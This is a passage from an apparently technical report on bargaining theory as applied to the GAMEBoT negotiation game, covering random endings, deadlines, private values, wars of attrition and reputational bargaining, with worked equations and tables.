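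|---|---|---|
| None | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| 1% | 0.554 | 0.451 |
| 10% | 0.550 | 0.500 |

A loss of 1% per round fixes the date of agreement but hardly changes the division. At 10%, player 1's advantage from making the first offer of the game offsets most of the disadvantage of not making the first offer in the risky rounds.

The possibility of mistakes is another reason to agree early. Suppose that a responder accidentally rejects one acceptable offer in ten. In a safe round this does no harm, because the players can agree in the next one. Two players who wait until round 9 to make acceptable offers lose the deal about 2% of the time, which lowers their combined payoff by about 0.65 of a point on average. If they start making acceptable offers in round 1, they almost never lose the deal.

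None of this predicts a rush of agreements just before the risk begins, though some other models do predict one before a deadline. In *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025), one player makes every offer, as in the absent-minded model described earlier, and only that player knows when the deadline has arrived. In one equilibrium, the proposer demands the better of two possible deals until the final period and only then sometimes concedes, because the responder might reject a bad last offer without realising that it is the last. Deals are then most frequent immediately before the deadline. A model that lost count of the rounds might produce something similar around round 8, though the other player would have less to fear from a rejection, which ends talks only a fifth of the time.

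Lin and colleagues report an average of 8 turns for the negotiation game, so matches do tend to last about as long as the safe phase. However, neither model is given the other's values, which is a reason for delay that the theory so far leaves out.

### A maximum number of rounds

If the players know that a game with a random ending will last at most T rounds, they can reason backward from round T, as in Ståhl's game, even though they will probably never reach it.

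With a 20% chance of ending, the proposer takes everything in round T, 0.2 in round T − 1 and 0.84 in round T − 2. In general, the proposer k rounds before the last gets

(1 − (−q)^(k+1))/(1 + q)

The shares continue 0.33, 0.74, 0.41, 0.67, 0.46 and so on, alternating above and below 0.556 and approaching it.

When the first eight rounds are safe, the proposer in round 1 gets the same share as the proposer in round 9 would. A limit on the number of rounds can therefore change the 5/9 division if it comes soon after the risk begins.

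| Known maximum, T | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 30 | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's share | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Player 1's points | 30 | 6 | 25.2 | 9.8 | 13.9 | 15.5 | 16.5 | 16.7 |

Even a last round that players are unlikely to reach can matter a little. If the game stops after round 20, a pair that rejects every offer reaches that round only 9% of the time, but player 1 still gets about 1.1 points less because of that possibility. From T = 21 on, the effect is less than one point in either direction. A designer who wants a cap to prevent endless games should set it well beyond round 21 or not tell the players what it is.

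### A chance of ending that changes

The same backward steps work when each round has its own chance of ending. The proposer in any round keeps 1 minus the continuation probability times the next proposer's share. Carried back to round 1, this gives player 1

1 − R₂ + R₃ − R₄ + …

where Rₙ is the chance that talks reach round n if the players reject every offer. The sum has a simple meaning. 1 − R₂ is the chance that talks would end after round 1, R₃ − R₄ is the chance that they would end after round 3, and so on. So player 1's share is the chance that the last round would be an odd one, or in other words, that player 1 would make the last offer if nobody ever accepted. Player 2's share is the chance that player 2 would.

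This holds if players are risk-neutral and patient, get nothing if talks fail, know the chances, and are sure that talks would end eventually. It covers every case so far. With a known tenth round, player 2 would certainly make the last offer, and gets everything. With a constant 20% chance of ending, whoever proposes first in the risky rounds would also propose last with probability 5/9.

Binmore and colleagues describe a more general method, due to Binmore, for a surplus that shrinks over time in any pattern. It stops the game after a finite number of rounds, finds the equilibrium payoffs by working backward, and then lets the number of rounds grow. If the unlimited game has a unique equilibrium outcome, the outcomes of the finite games converge to it.

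The rule Cao and colleagues used for their trained agents is a good test because it combines a rising risk with a known maximum. Suppose the number of rounds comes from a Poisson distribution with mean 7, truncated to the range 4 to 10, and the other player can still respond to the last offer. The table shows, for each round, the chance that a rejection ends talks and the proposer's share.

| Round | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
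|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Player 2 | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 | Player 2 |
| Chance of ending after a rejection | 11% | 18% | 25% | 33% | 43% | 59% | 100% |
| Proposer's share | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

Player 2 proposes in round 4, the first risky one, and gets 0.54. The three safe rounds before it don't change this split, so player 1 gets 0.46. Both players know that player 2 would propose in round 10, the last possible round, but this gives player 2 only a small advantage because talks would probably have ended before then. The last round has a 46% chance of being odd and a 54% chance of being even.

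In Cao and colleagues' own game, the advantage goes to the player who moves second to last, because an offer made on the last turn gets no answer. When the number of turns is even, that player is Player 1, who gets 0.54, compared with the whole amount under the original limit of 10 turns.

Their change removes nearly all of the first mover's theoretical advantage, even though the game still has a last round. The advantage shrinks because neither player can predict who will make the last offer. Ståhl's game with a coin toss for the proposer gives the same result, although its players know which round is last and don't know who will propose in it.

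*A non-cooperative bargaining game with risk averse players and an uncertain finite horizon* (Harrington, 1986) studies this kind of ending with risk-averse players. Their shares no longer equal their chances of making the last offer. If player 1 has square-root utility and player 2 is risk-neutral, working backward through the Poisson rule in the table gives player 1 a share of 0.31 instead of 0.46. If the roles are reversed, player 2's share falls from 0.54 to 0.37. These losses are about as large as the square-root player's loss under a constant 20% chance of ending.

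A random ending can still favor one player. Suppose a designer, quite naturally, counts one offer from each player as a round and draws for the end only after both have made an offer. The length of the game is just as uncertain, but player 2 always makes the last offer. Talks can end when player 1 rejects an offer but not when player 2 does, so in theory player 2 gets everything, however small the chance of ending.

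*Stochastic Orders of Proposing Players in Bargaining* (Houba, 2005) analyses a large family of such rules, in which the risk depends on who has just proposed and not on the date. After a rejection, the same player may propose again, the other may take over, or talks may end. Houba proves that any such rule is equivalent to ordinary alternating offers with adjusted continuation probabilities. The responder's adjusted probability is the chance that the responder proposes next, divided by the chance that either the responder proposes next or talks end.

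Suppose that a rejection ends talks with probability 0.2 and that a coin toss otherwise picks the next proposer. The responder proposes next with probability 0.4, so the adjusted probability is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, and the first proposer gets 0.60. This is more than the 5/9 the first proposer gets when players alternate, because the responder is no longer sure to propose next if talks continue. If the players alternate but a rejection ends talks 10% of the time after player 1's offers and 20% of the time after player 2's, player 1 gets 0.36 despite going first. If the two risks are swapped, player 1 gets 0.71.

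Houba's results also show that a proposer's advantage does not always vanish when offers follow each other quickly. It vanishes under strict alternation, because the risk per offer falls towards zero while the turn still changes after every offer. But if the turn changes only occasionally, and at any moment is four times as likely to change as talks are to end, the adjusted probability is 0.8 however short the gap between offers, and the current proposer keeps an advantage of 5/9 to 4/9.

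### The endings compared

The table gives the first proposer's share when both players know each other's values and get nothing without a deal. Both are risk-neutral, and patient except where noted. The chance of ending is 20% in every risky round except under the Poisson rules.

| Ending | First proposer's share | Round of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One round only | 1 | 1 |
| Known last round, the 10th | 0 | Any from 1 to 10 |
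| Known last round, the 10th, with 10% lost per round | 0.34 | 1 |
| Risk from round 1 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Risk from round 1, known maximum of 10 rounds | 0.50 | 1 |
| First risky rejection in round 9 | 0.56 | Any from 1 to 9 |
| First risky rejection in round 8 | 0.44 | Any from 1 to 8 |
| First risky rejection in round 9, with 1% lost per round | 0.55 | 1 |
| First risky rejection in round 9, known maximum of 12 rounds | 0.33 | Any from 1 to 9 |
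| Poisson length, 4 to 10 rounds | 0.46 | Any from 1 to 4 |
| Poisson length, 4 to 10 turns, last offer unanswered | 0.54 | Any from 1 to 3 |
| Risk only after every second offer, from round 2 | 0 | 1 or 2 |

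## Concession when each side's values are private

So far, both players have known exactly what a deal is worth to the other. In GAMEBoT they don't, so each can use what the other offers or accepts as evidence of what the other would settle for.

Suppose a buyer would pay up to 0.9 for something that costs the seller nothing, and the seller will make the last offer. If the buyer reveals this value beforehand, the seller will ask just under 0.9 and the buyer will gain almost nothing. If the buyer reveals nothing, a seller who thinks every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely does best to ask 0.5, which leaves the buyer a gain of 0.4. So a buyer has no reason to concede early while refusing an offer carries no penalty.

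When refusing an offer carries no risk of losing the deal, every buyer can refuse, so the seller learns nothing from a refusal. When refusing does carry that risk, the player with the most to gain from a deal is hurt most by it. A buyer with a high value will pay a higher price to avoid the risk, so a refusal becomes believable evidence of a low value.

In the match that Lin and colleagues print, player 2 may have concealed a little about which items it valued. The third kind of item was worth nothing to player 2, yet player 2's opening demand kept one of the five units and left player 1 four. Giving up all five would have given player 1 useful information about player 2's values. Keeping one could equally have been carelessness.

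### Two offers to one buyer

Suppose the seller makes two offers, each a price that the buyer accepts or rejects. The item costs the seller nothing. Only the buyer knows the buyer's value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Both players are patient and risk-neutral, and the seller can't promise in advance what the second price will be.

If buyers with values above some cutoff c accept the first price, the remaining buyers have values between 0 and c, so the seller's best second price is c/2. A buyer whose value is exactly c must be indifferent between buying now and waiting, so the seller sets the cutoff by choosing the first price.

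If the first rejection is free, this buyer will pay no more now than later, so the first price is also c/2. The seller earns

(1 − c) × c/2 + (c/2)² = c/2 − c²/4

on average, which is largest at c = 1. Nobody buys in the first round. The seller opens at 0.50 or more, asks 0.50 in the second round, and sells half the time. Opening at 0.45 instead would tempt the top tenth of buyers, but the seller would then want to charge the others 0.45 too, and would earn 0.2475 instead of 0.25.

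Now let the first rejection end talks with probability 0.2. The buyer at the cutoff gains c − c/2 from waiting, but only 80% of the time. The first price P must satisfy

c − P = 0.8 × (c − c/2), so P = 0.6c

and the seller earns

(1 − c) × 0.6c + 0.8 × (c/2)² = 0.6c − 0.4c²

The seller's expected gain is largest at c = 0.75, where c is the buyer value at which accepting the first price and waiting are equally good. The seller asks 0.45 and then, if talks survive, 0.375. Talks survive with probability 0.8, so a buyer with a value of 0.9 gains 0.45 by accepting at once and 0.8 × 0.525 = 0.42 by waiting, and accepts. A buyer with a value of 0.7 gains 0.25 by accepting and 0.26 by waiting, and refuses. Both buyers would save 0.075 at the lower price, but the buyer with the higher value has more to lose if talks end.

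A quarter of buyers accept the first offer. Of the other three-quarters, 80% hear the second offer and half of those accept it, which adds 0.30. The chance of a deal is therefore 0.55, up from 0.50. At the same prices without the random draw, every buyer with a value above 0.375 would have bought, or 62.5% of them. The draw reduces the chance of a deal by 7.5 percentage points, but the lower prices raise it by more.

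The prospect of a price cut lowers the seller's average earnings from 0.25 to 0.225 and raises the buyer's average gain from 0.125 to 0.1625. A seller who could commit to never cutting the price would ask 0.50 and still earn 0.25, but a buyer who expects a cut is less willing to pay that much.

| Chance of ending after the first rejection | First price | Second price | Buyers who accept at once | Chance of a deal |
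|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 or more | 0.50 | None | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.465 | 0.423 | 15% | 0.535 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.375 | 25% | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 40% | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.50 | None | 50% | 0.50 |

The seller in effect makes a single offer in both the top and bottom rows, because nobody accepts the first offer in the top row and the game always ends before the second in the bottom row. The chance of a deal peaks at 0.556, when the chance of ending is one in three, so a 20% chance of ending already brings it close to the maximum for this short game.

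### A free round in front

Add a third offer, before the other two, that the buyer can refuse at no risk. Suppose buyers above c accept it. The rest of the game is a copy of the one above, shrunk by the factor c, with prices of 0.45c and 0.375c. The buyer at the cutoff can be sure of paying 0.45c in the next round, so won't pay more than that now. The seller's average earnings are

(1 − c) × 0.45c + 0.225c² = 0.45c − 0.225c²

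and these are again largest at c = 1, so nobody trades in the free round. Selling to a few high-value buyers early brings in no more per sale than selling to them one round later, and it forces the seller to cut the price for everyone else. The argument doesn't depend on how many free rounds there are, so eight of them would also pass without a deal.

When values are known, the players could agree in any safe round or wait for the first risky one, and theory does not predict which. It does when values are private, at least if the uninformed player makes all the offers.

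### Eight safe rounds, then an open-ended risk

GAMEBoT's rule has no last offer, so the two-offer game only approximates it. A closer version uses the full rule, with the seller still making all the offers.

In the risky rounds, every round is a smaller copy of the one before. If the remaining buyers have values between 0 and c, the seller asks a × c and buyers above b × c accept. Indifference at the cutoff requires b − a = qb(1 − a), and the seller's best choice of cutoff is b = 1/(2 − qb). Together these give

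a = √p/(1 + √p) and b = 1/(1 + √p)

The chance that talks ever reach a deal also works out to 1/(1 + √p), which is 0.69 at p = 0.2.

| Round | Price | Chance that the deal comes in this round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 0.31 or more | 0 |
| 9 | 0.31 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.21 | 17% |
| 11 | 0.15 | 9% |
| 12 and later | 0.10, then lower | 12% |
| Never | | 31% |

Nearly half of all deals come in round 9. The start of the risk affects timing as a deadline does in other models, except that deals keep trickling in afterwards. The players also lose some deals, which never happens when patient players know each other's values and the surplus is finely divisible.

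When the chance of ending, p, is smaller, more negotiations reach a deal, but deals take longer. At p = 0.01, the opening price is only 0.09 and 91% of negotiations reach a deal, but only 9% of the remaining buyers accept in any one round. At p = 0.5, the opening price is 0.41 and 59% reach a deal. The seller does worse as p falls because the buyer has less reason to accept before the next price cut.

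These numbers come from the equilibrium in which a buyer's answer depends only on the current price and the buyer's own value. In games with a known maximum number of risky offers, the equilibrium approaches this one as the maximum grows. Without a maximum, other equilibria exist in which the seller keeps prices high because any cut would convince buyers that more cuts were coming.

Unlike in this model, GAMEBoT's players take turns making offers and both have private values, so an offer can reveal information as well as an answer can. Players should still wait in safe rounds, because when delay has no downside, disclosure can only hurt. The exact prices and the 69% won't carry over. GAMEBoT's players also have a reason to disclose that this buyer lacks, because they can often both gain by trading items they value differently, and a player who hides everything may miss the trade.

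### Strikes and deadlines

Economists have studied a similar problem in strikes, where the firm knows how profitable it is and the union does not. The union can find out by holding out, since a profitable firm loses more from a stoppage and should settle sooner. But if offers follow each other quickly, the union should learn this soon, which makes long strikes hard to explain this way.

Under the formula above, if each rejection carries a 1% risk of breakdown, the seller needs 24 offers before nine-tenths of buyers would have accepted, and the total risk of breakdown by then is 21%. If offers come a hundred times as often, so that each rejection carries a 0.01% risk, the seller needs 231 offers but the total risk is only 2.3%. As offers become still more frequent, the time the process takes shrinks towards zero.

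Hart (1989), in *Bargaining and Strikes*, starts from this difficulty and shows that substantial strikes are possible if there is a small but not insignificant delay between offers and if the firm's profitability is liable to fall after the strike has gone on for a certain time. The free round above is an extreme case of the second condition. While waiting causes no loss, even a buyer with a high value waits, so the two sides don't settle until delay begins to cause a loss.

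Both conditions hold under GAMEBoT's rule, because players can make at most one offer per round and the rule penalizes delay only from round 9. Hart's argument should therefore apply fairly directly. However, a strike destroys output from its first day, while eight rounds of refusals in GAMEBoT waste only computing time.

*Bargaining with Deadlines and Private Information* (2013), by William Fuchs and Andrzej Skrzypacz, finds a different pattern when the deadline is known. In its model, a seller makes frequent offers to a buyer with a private value, both are impatient, and talks must stop at a fixed date. Deals come gradually before the deadline, then in a burst when it arrives. The seller can't lower the price after the last offer, so buyers who were waiting for a lower price must accept or reject that offer.

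They also find that worse consequences of failure lead to more trade, with a larger share of deals coming at the last minute. An example with a single final offer shows why trade rises. If failure gives both players nothing, the seller asks 0.50 and sells to half the buyers. If failure instead leads to arbitration that gives each player a quarter of the buyer's value, a buyer with value v accepts only a price of at most 0.75v, and the seller gets something even from buyers who refuse. The seller's best price is then 0.45, which only buyers with values above 0.6 accept, so sales fall from 50% to 40%.

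The effect of the failure payoff should carry over to a random ending, where a zero payoff for both sides likewise gives them more to lose by refusing. The burst at the end cannot carry over, because no round is known to be the last. The burst in round 9 of the table has a different cause: buyers accept there because delay has just begun to reduce their expected gain, and the seller can still cut the price afterwards.

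### Offers that may arrive too late

Late deals, which are also common in laboratory bargaining with deadlines, can have explanations other than private values. *Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control* (Ma and Manove, 1993) attributes them to the players' lack of control over timing. The players share a fixed deadline and can delay an offer as long as they like, but each offer takes a random time to reach the other side, drawn evenly from a fixed range.

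Without the random delay, the player whose turn it is could wait until the last instant and present an ultimatum. Simsek and Yildiz (2009), in *Durable Bargaining Power and Stochastic Deadlines*, point out that the opponent can only wait for the offer. The random delay makes it risky to hold the offer back. If the delay is equally likely to be any length up to an hour, an offer sent 30 minutes before the deadline has only an even chance of arriving in time. One sent early enough will arrive, but it leaves the other player time to refuse and reply.

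In equilibrium, the players first stay silent, then reject each other's offers, and finally agree late or, sometimes, miss the deadline. The expected division is close to an even split.

The near-even split has a parallel under a random ending, where neither side can be sure of making the last offer either. The missed deadlines don't carry over, because talks with a publicly announced chance of ending can stop only after a rejection. A player with nothing to learn about the opponent can therefore settle in the first risky round without risking a breakdown, whereas Ma and Manove's players can lose a deal because an acceptable offer is still on its way at the deadline.

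### Deadlines that only one side knows

*Bargaining with Deadlines* (Sandholm and Vulkan, 1999) analyses automated negotiators that each have a firm private deadline and can make or accept offers at any moment. In the only equilibrium outcome, both wait until the earlier deadline, when the player who has reached it concedes everything to the other.

Suppose player 1 must stop at hour 3 and player 2 at hour 7. They reach no agreement for three hours, and then player 1 gives player 2 the whole surplus. Player 1 would gladly have settled for half at hour 1. But an offer of half suggests that the player making it expects to run out of time, so player 2 does better to wait. If player 2 did accept, player 1 would learn that player 2's deadline was probably early too, and that player 1 would probably have gotten more by holding out. Either player would therefore regret offering a compromise, whether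 the other accepted or refused.

Sandholm and Vulkan also find that in most cases a player's payoff does not depend on their impatience or attitude to risk. But under a random ending, a player with square-root utility gets far less than a risk-neutral opponent.

Their result depends on one player being able to outlast the other. A public random ending rules this out because both players face the same draw after the same rejection. One player could again outlast the other if either also had a private limit. In GAMEBoT's safe rounds, for example, a player who secretly had to stop after round 6 would be in much the same position as player 1 above, because the opponent could wait without losing anything.

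From round 9 onward, turning down half the surplus in the hope of getting all of it is worthwhile only if the opponent is almost certain to give in within three rejections.

In *Bargaining with Absentmindedness*, by contrast, the player who doesn't know the time gains from not knowing it. In the equilibrium described earlier, the proposer asks for their preferred deal of the two until the last round. The responder accepts it with a fixed probability, equal to the proposer's payoff from the responder's preferred deal divided by the proposer's payoff from their own. If those payoffs are 10 and 20 points, the responder accepts half the time.

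With four rounds, half the negotiations then end in round 1, a quarter in round 2 and an eighth in round 3. The remaining eighth reach round 4, where the proposer sometimes gives in. The model therefore has a deadline effect only in the share of open talks that end in a deal, which is highest in the last round. In a long game, very few negotiations get that far.

The paper proves that equilibrium play is the same whether the responder forgets the date or fixes one acceptance rule in advance and applies it in every round. Its example is a union committee whose mandate lists the proposals it may accept and does not change as the deadline approaches. An employer who knows this can't expect a last-minute ultimatum to work.

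Players delay less when they can divide the surplus finely. Suppose the proposer planned to concede a share x in the next round. If players are at all impatient, the responder will accept slightly less than x now, and the same reasoning applies to that smaller concession. So if the proposer's strategy ignores past offers, the proposer offers nothing and the responder accepts at once. Delay returns only if players are perfectly patient and the proposer's strategy can depend on the history of the talks. GAMEBoT's players lose nothing by waiting and can't split an item, so the version with two possible deals is probably the better guide to them.

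Even so, a random ending gives a forgetful player little to exploit, because there is no last-minute ultimatum to refuse and the risky rounds are all alike. With known values and 30 points to divide, player 2 should accept 13.3 points or more in every round of GAMEBoT, safe or risky, so losing count does player 2 no harm. Player 1 should hold out for 16.7 up to round 8 and accept 13.3 afterwards. If player 1 had to use one threshold throughout and chose 13.3, it would lose 3.3 points, because player 2 could wait until round 8 and offer exactly 13.3.

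### When both sides expect to be stronger later

Simsek and Yildiz argue that players can also delay agreement because they disagree about the future, even when they know everything about each other. If each expects to have 60% of the bargaining power later, together they expect 120% of the surplus, and no division today satisfies both.

In one model, a player's bargaining power is the share of the gain from agreeing now that goes to that player, and it changes over time. A deadline makes optimism matter more because each player's share then depends heavily on who is strong when the deadline arrives. If both players are optimistic enough about their bargaining power at a fixed deadline, they refuse every deal until then and settle when it arrives. A random deadline has the same effect if it is likely to fall within a short interval and bargaining power changes slowly during that interval.

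One of their examples is close to GAMEBoT's rule. Talks can't end before a known date, and after it they end at a constant rate. The balance of power resets at random times, and both players overestimate how well they will do after a reset. They wait until the known date to agree if the rate of ending is high enough compared with the rate at which power shifts.

If waiting loses nothing until the risk of talks ending begins, any amount of optimism is enough to prevent early agreement. Suppose talks end at a rate of 0.2 per round once the risk begins, power resets every ten rounds on average, and each player expects a 60% share after a reset. Long before the risk begins, the two players' expected shares add up to about 1.12, more than the whole, so they can't agree. But if each round of delay reduces the surplus by 1%, they disagree only during the last four rounds or so before the risk begins.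 With eight safe rounds, they would settle at the start.

The paper recommends a more uncertain deadline as a remedy for delay. It shows that if power shifts so fast that its current state doesn't help predict the next moment, players who make frequent offers agree almost immediately under any uncertainty about the deadline. The proof assumes that delay hurts the players from the start. Without that assumption, it would show that players don't wait beyond the safe rounds, but they might still wait through them. A designer who wants earlier deals under GAMEBoT's rule would probably do better to add a small penalty or risk to the early rounds than to make the later ones less predictable.

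A public announcement also prevents disagreement about the chance of ending, which is one possible source of optimism. GAMEBoT's fixed order of offers removes another, since neither player can hope to propose more often than the rules allow. But the players can still be too optimistic if they read the rules differently. Suppose player 1 thinks that a rejection first becomes risky in round 9, player 2 thinks round 8, and each assumes that the other agrees. Both then expect to make the first risky offer and get 16.7 points. Only 30 points are available and their expected shares add up to 33.3, so they can't settle in rounds 1 to 7. In round 8 player 2 offers 13.3, which player 1 refuses. If player 2 has read the rule correctly, that refusal has a 20% chance of ending the talks with nothing for either player.

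## Standoffs between players who refuse to move

Suppose both players in GAMEBoT's game ask for 18 of the 30 points and neither will lower the demand. They can reach a deal only if one of them gives in and takes 12. Private values can delay a deal, as the last section showed, but here both players know what every division is worth to each of them. Each holds out because the other might give in first. Game theorists call this a war of attrition.

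### How fast each player gives in

The players demand a₁ and a₂, which add up to more than 1. Player 1 gets 1 − a₂ by giving in, and a₁ if player 2 gives in. To keep the algebra simple, time is continuous and a player can give in at any moment. Talks break down at a rate of h per round, leaving both players with nothing, so the chance of a breakdown in a short time dt is h × dt. For now, both players are risk-neutral and patient.

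Neither player can plan to give in at a fixed later round. If player 1 planned to give in two rounds from now, player 2 would hold out until then, and player 1 would do better to give in at once and avoid the risk that bargaining ends first. In equilibrium, each player gives in at random, at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between waiting and giving in.

If player 1 waits for a short time dt, talks end with probability h × dt, and player 1 loses the 1 − a₂ available by giving in. If player 2 gives in at rate λ₂, then with probability λ₂ × dt player 1 gets a₁ instead of 1 − a₂, a gain of a₁ + a₂ − 1. The loss and the gain balance when

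λ₂ = h(1 − a₂)/(a₁ + a₂ − 1)

Swapping the subscripts gives player 1's rate. Fanning and Wolitzky's (2020) survey, *Reputational Bargaining*, derives the same formula for impatient players, with a discount rate in place of h.

When both players ask for 60% and h is 0.2, each gives in at a rate of 0.2 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.4 per round. Waiting for a hundredth of a round then loses a player 0.002 × 12 points on average and gains 0.004 × 6, and both products are 0.024. (A rate of 0.2 means an 18% chance of ending over a whole round, slightly less than GAMEBoT's 20%.)

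In the safe rounds h is zero, so the formula gives a rate of zero. If player 2 were gradually giving in during those rounds, player 1 would lose nothing by waiting and would never give in first. One player may still give in outright in a safe round after deciding that the contest is lost. But the contest in which both might give in at any moment starts only once there is a risk of bargaining ending.

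### Why a smaller risk saves no deals

At h = 0.2, player 1 gives in at a rate of 0.4, player 2 gives in at a rate of 0.4, and talks break down at a rate of 0.2. The standoff therefore lasts one round on average, and it ends in failure 20% of the time. For any equal demands a, the chance of failure is

h/(h + 2λ) = 2a − 1

and h has cancelled out. With unequal demands the chance is a₁ + a₂ − 1, the amount by which the demands exceed the surplus. Two players who each ask for 55% fail 10% of the time, and two who each ask for 75% fail half the time.

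As the risk falls, each player's rate of giving in falls in proportion. At h = 0.01, each gives in at a rate of 0.02 and the standoff lasts 20 rounds on average, but 20% of talks still fail. Each player earns 12 points on average, no more than by giving in at the start.

Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, prove a more general version for confrontations that may end in a disaster neither side wants, such as a nuclear crisis. They credit the original idea to a 1986 paper by Barry Nalebuff. In their model, the side that gives in gets 1 and the other gets 1 + θ, but both get nothing if disaster comes first. The risk at each moment may rise or fall over time, as long as the total risk builds up smoothly and disaster would eventually come if neither side gave in. Each side decides how much total risk to bear before giving in, so if the risk grows faster,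 each gives in sooner and bears the same total risk. When both sides know that the stakes are equal, the chance of settling before disaster is 2/(2 + θ). If both sides demand 60%, the winner gets 18 points and the loser gets 12, so θ is 0.5 and the chance of settling is 0.8.

They conclude that measures such as hotlines and wider buffer zones can't be presumed to make peace more likely if they only postpone the danger. Likewise, a designer who lowers GAMEBoT's 20% chance of ending can't presume that players will lose fewer deals.

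### The same standoff in whole rounds

GAMEBoT's players can't give in at any moment. A player gives in by accepting an offer, and so can do it only every other round. Suppose both always propose 60% for themselves. A responder who accepts gets 1 − a. One who rejects becomes the proposer with probability q, and a responder who is indifferent must therefore expect (1 − a)/q as the proposer. The two players' average payoffs add up to (1 − a)(1 + 1/q), and whatever is missing from 1 is the chance of failure:

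1 − (1 − a)(1 + 1/q)

At p = 0.2 this is 10%, half the continuous-time figure.

| Risk per round | Average length in rounds, continuous time | Talks that fail | Average number of risky rounds, whole rounds | Talks that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 20% | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 20% | 1.4 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 20% | 2.4 | 16% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 20% | 4.4 | 18% |
| 0.01 | 20 | 20% | 20.4 | 20% |

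When bargaining takes place in whole rounds, a smaller chance of ending leads to more lost deals. If the chance of ending, p, is a third or more, the responder prefers a certain 12 points to a chance of 18 and gives in at once. At p = 0.2, the responder accepts with probability 0.64 in each risky round, so 64% of standoffs end in a deal in round 9, 18% in round 10 and 5% in round 11.

### What changes the failure rate

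Other assumptions also matter, so the table starts from the continuous-time standoff at 60% each with h = 0.2 and changes one at a time.

| Change | Talks that fail |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| A deal loses value at a rate of 5% per round | 17% |
| Each player gets 3 points if talks fail | 25% |
| Both players have square-root utility | 10% |

Failure payoffs reduce what players lose if talks fail, so both give in more slowly. Risk aversion makes them give in faster. In both cases h still cancels out. Impatience is the exception, because it gives players a reason to settle that doesn't shrink along with h. With the same 5% loss per round and h = 0.02, only 7% of talks fail, but the players still average 12 points each because they lose as much to delay as they gain from fewer failed talks.

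Private information about the stakes also helps the two sides settle in time. Suppose that in Sorokin and Winter's model θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If neither side knows its own θ and both go by the average of 0.5, the chance that they settle in time is 80%. If each privately knows its own, the chance rises to 87%, because a side that learns it has little to gain gives in early, which ends the confrontation. Higher stakes make settling less likely. If high values of θ are more common, so that its average is two-thirds, the chance falls from 87% to 81%, and both sides are worse off on average even though winning is worth more.

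The result also fails if talks are certain to stop at a known last round, because whoever answers the final offer will take 12 points over nothing. The most important limit is that the demands are fixed in advance. The chance of failure depends entirely on how far apart the demands are, and a different chance of the talks ending might lead players to demand different amounts.

Even with fixed demands, this waiting game has many equilibria. In one, player 2 is certain to give in at the start because player 2 expects player 1 never to. In another, player 2 gives in at the start half the time, and otherwise both players continue at the rates above, so the overall failure rate is half as large. The theory alone doesn't determine which player is in the weaker position.

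### Players who may really be stubborn

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) adds a small chance that each player is truly stubborn. A stubborn player always asks for the same share and never accepts less. Ordinary players can imitate this, and the longer a player holds out, the more likely it looks that the player is stubborn. The players in the paper are impatient, but if they are instead patient and risk-neutral and face a constant chance of ending, h, then h replaces the discount rate.

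Let z be the initial chance that a player is stubborn. An ordinary player gives in at the rate λ found above, so after a time of

T = −ln(z)/λ

every ordinary player would have given in, and anyone still holding out must be stubborn. With z = 0.1 and λ = 0.4, this takes 5.8 rounds.

In equilibrium both players must reach this point at the same time. If player 1 got there first, player 2 would know there was no hope of player 1 giving in and would concede immediately. Player 1 would foresee that and hold on a little longer for the prize, instead of giving in at the rate the equilibrium requires. So for both to arrive together, the player who would otherwise get there later must give in at the very start with some probability.

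Suppose that player 1 has a 10% chance of being stubborn, player 2 has a 1% chance, and both ask for 18 points. If neither gave in at the start, player 2 would need 11.5 rounds of refusing to prove itself stubborn, twice as long as player 1. Player 2 therefore gives in at the start 90% of the time. If it doesn't, the chance that it is stubborn rises to 10%, the same as player 1's. When not stubborn, player 1 averages 17.4 points and player 2 only 12, so a small difference in the chance of being stubborn gets player 1 nearly all of the 18 points it asked for.

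If each player has a 10% chance of being truly stubborn, neither gives in at the start and about 20.3% of talks fail, barely more than in the plain standoff. Only 1% of pairs consist of two truly stubborn players, so in nearly all the failures at least one player was only pretending to be stubborn.

Abreu and Gul show that when offers come frequently, a player who lowers a demand without giving in completely, such as from 18 points to 16, does about as badly from then on as by giving in. Only an ordinary player would lower the demand, so the change reveals that the player was only pretending to be stubborn. The survey traces the explanation to Roger Myerson. A player known to be ordinary keeps waiting only if the other seems likely to give way soon. Each time the other doesn't, they look more stubborn, and with frequent offers the waiting player loses hope almost immediately.

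The absence of haggling is the least realistic part of the theory, and Fanning and Wolitzky themselves call it somewhat counterfactual. The theory also fits GAMEBoT loosely at best, because an offer there is not a small step in time: each rejection in the risky rounds has a 20% chance of ending talks. In the match that Lin and colleagues print, player 1 lowered its demand and later raised it again, which no stubborn type in the model would do.

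### Why modest demands win

The formula for λ implies that a player with a smaller demand gives in at a higher rate, because the opponent has more to lose by waiting. A player with a higher rate convinces the opponent of their stubbornness sooner, since holding out is stronger evidence of it.

Suppose both players have a 1% chance of being stubborn, and player 1 asks for 55% while player 2 asks for 65%. Player 2 then gives in at the start 64% of the time. If each player's chance of being stubborn is instead one in a million, player 2 gives in at the start 95% of the time. The rarer stubborn players are, the more likely the player who asks for more is to give in at the start, provided neither player is far more likely to be stubborn than the other.

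Ordinary players have a reason to imitate stubborn types who make moderate demands. Abreu and Gul find that when many types are possible and all are very rare, players agree almost at once and divide the surplus in inverse proportion to their rates of impatience. If player 1's payoff shrinks by 1% per round and player 2's by 2%, player 1 gets two-thirds. Both players face the same chance of a public random ending, so patient, risk-neutral players would each get half, as they do under alternating offers when that chance is very small.

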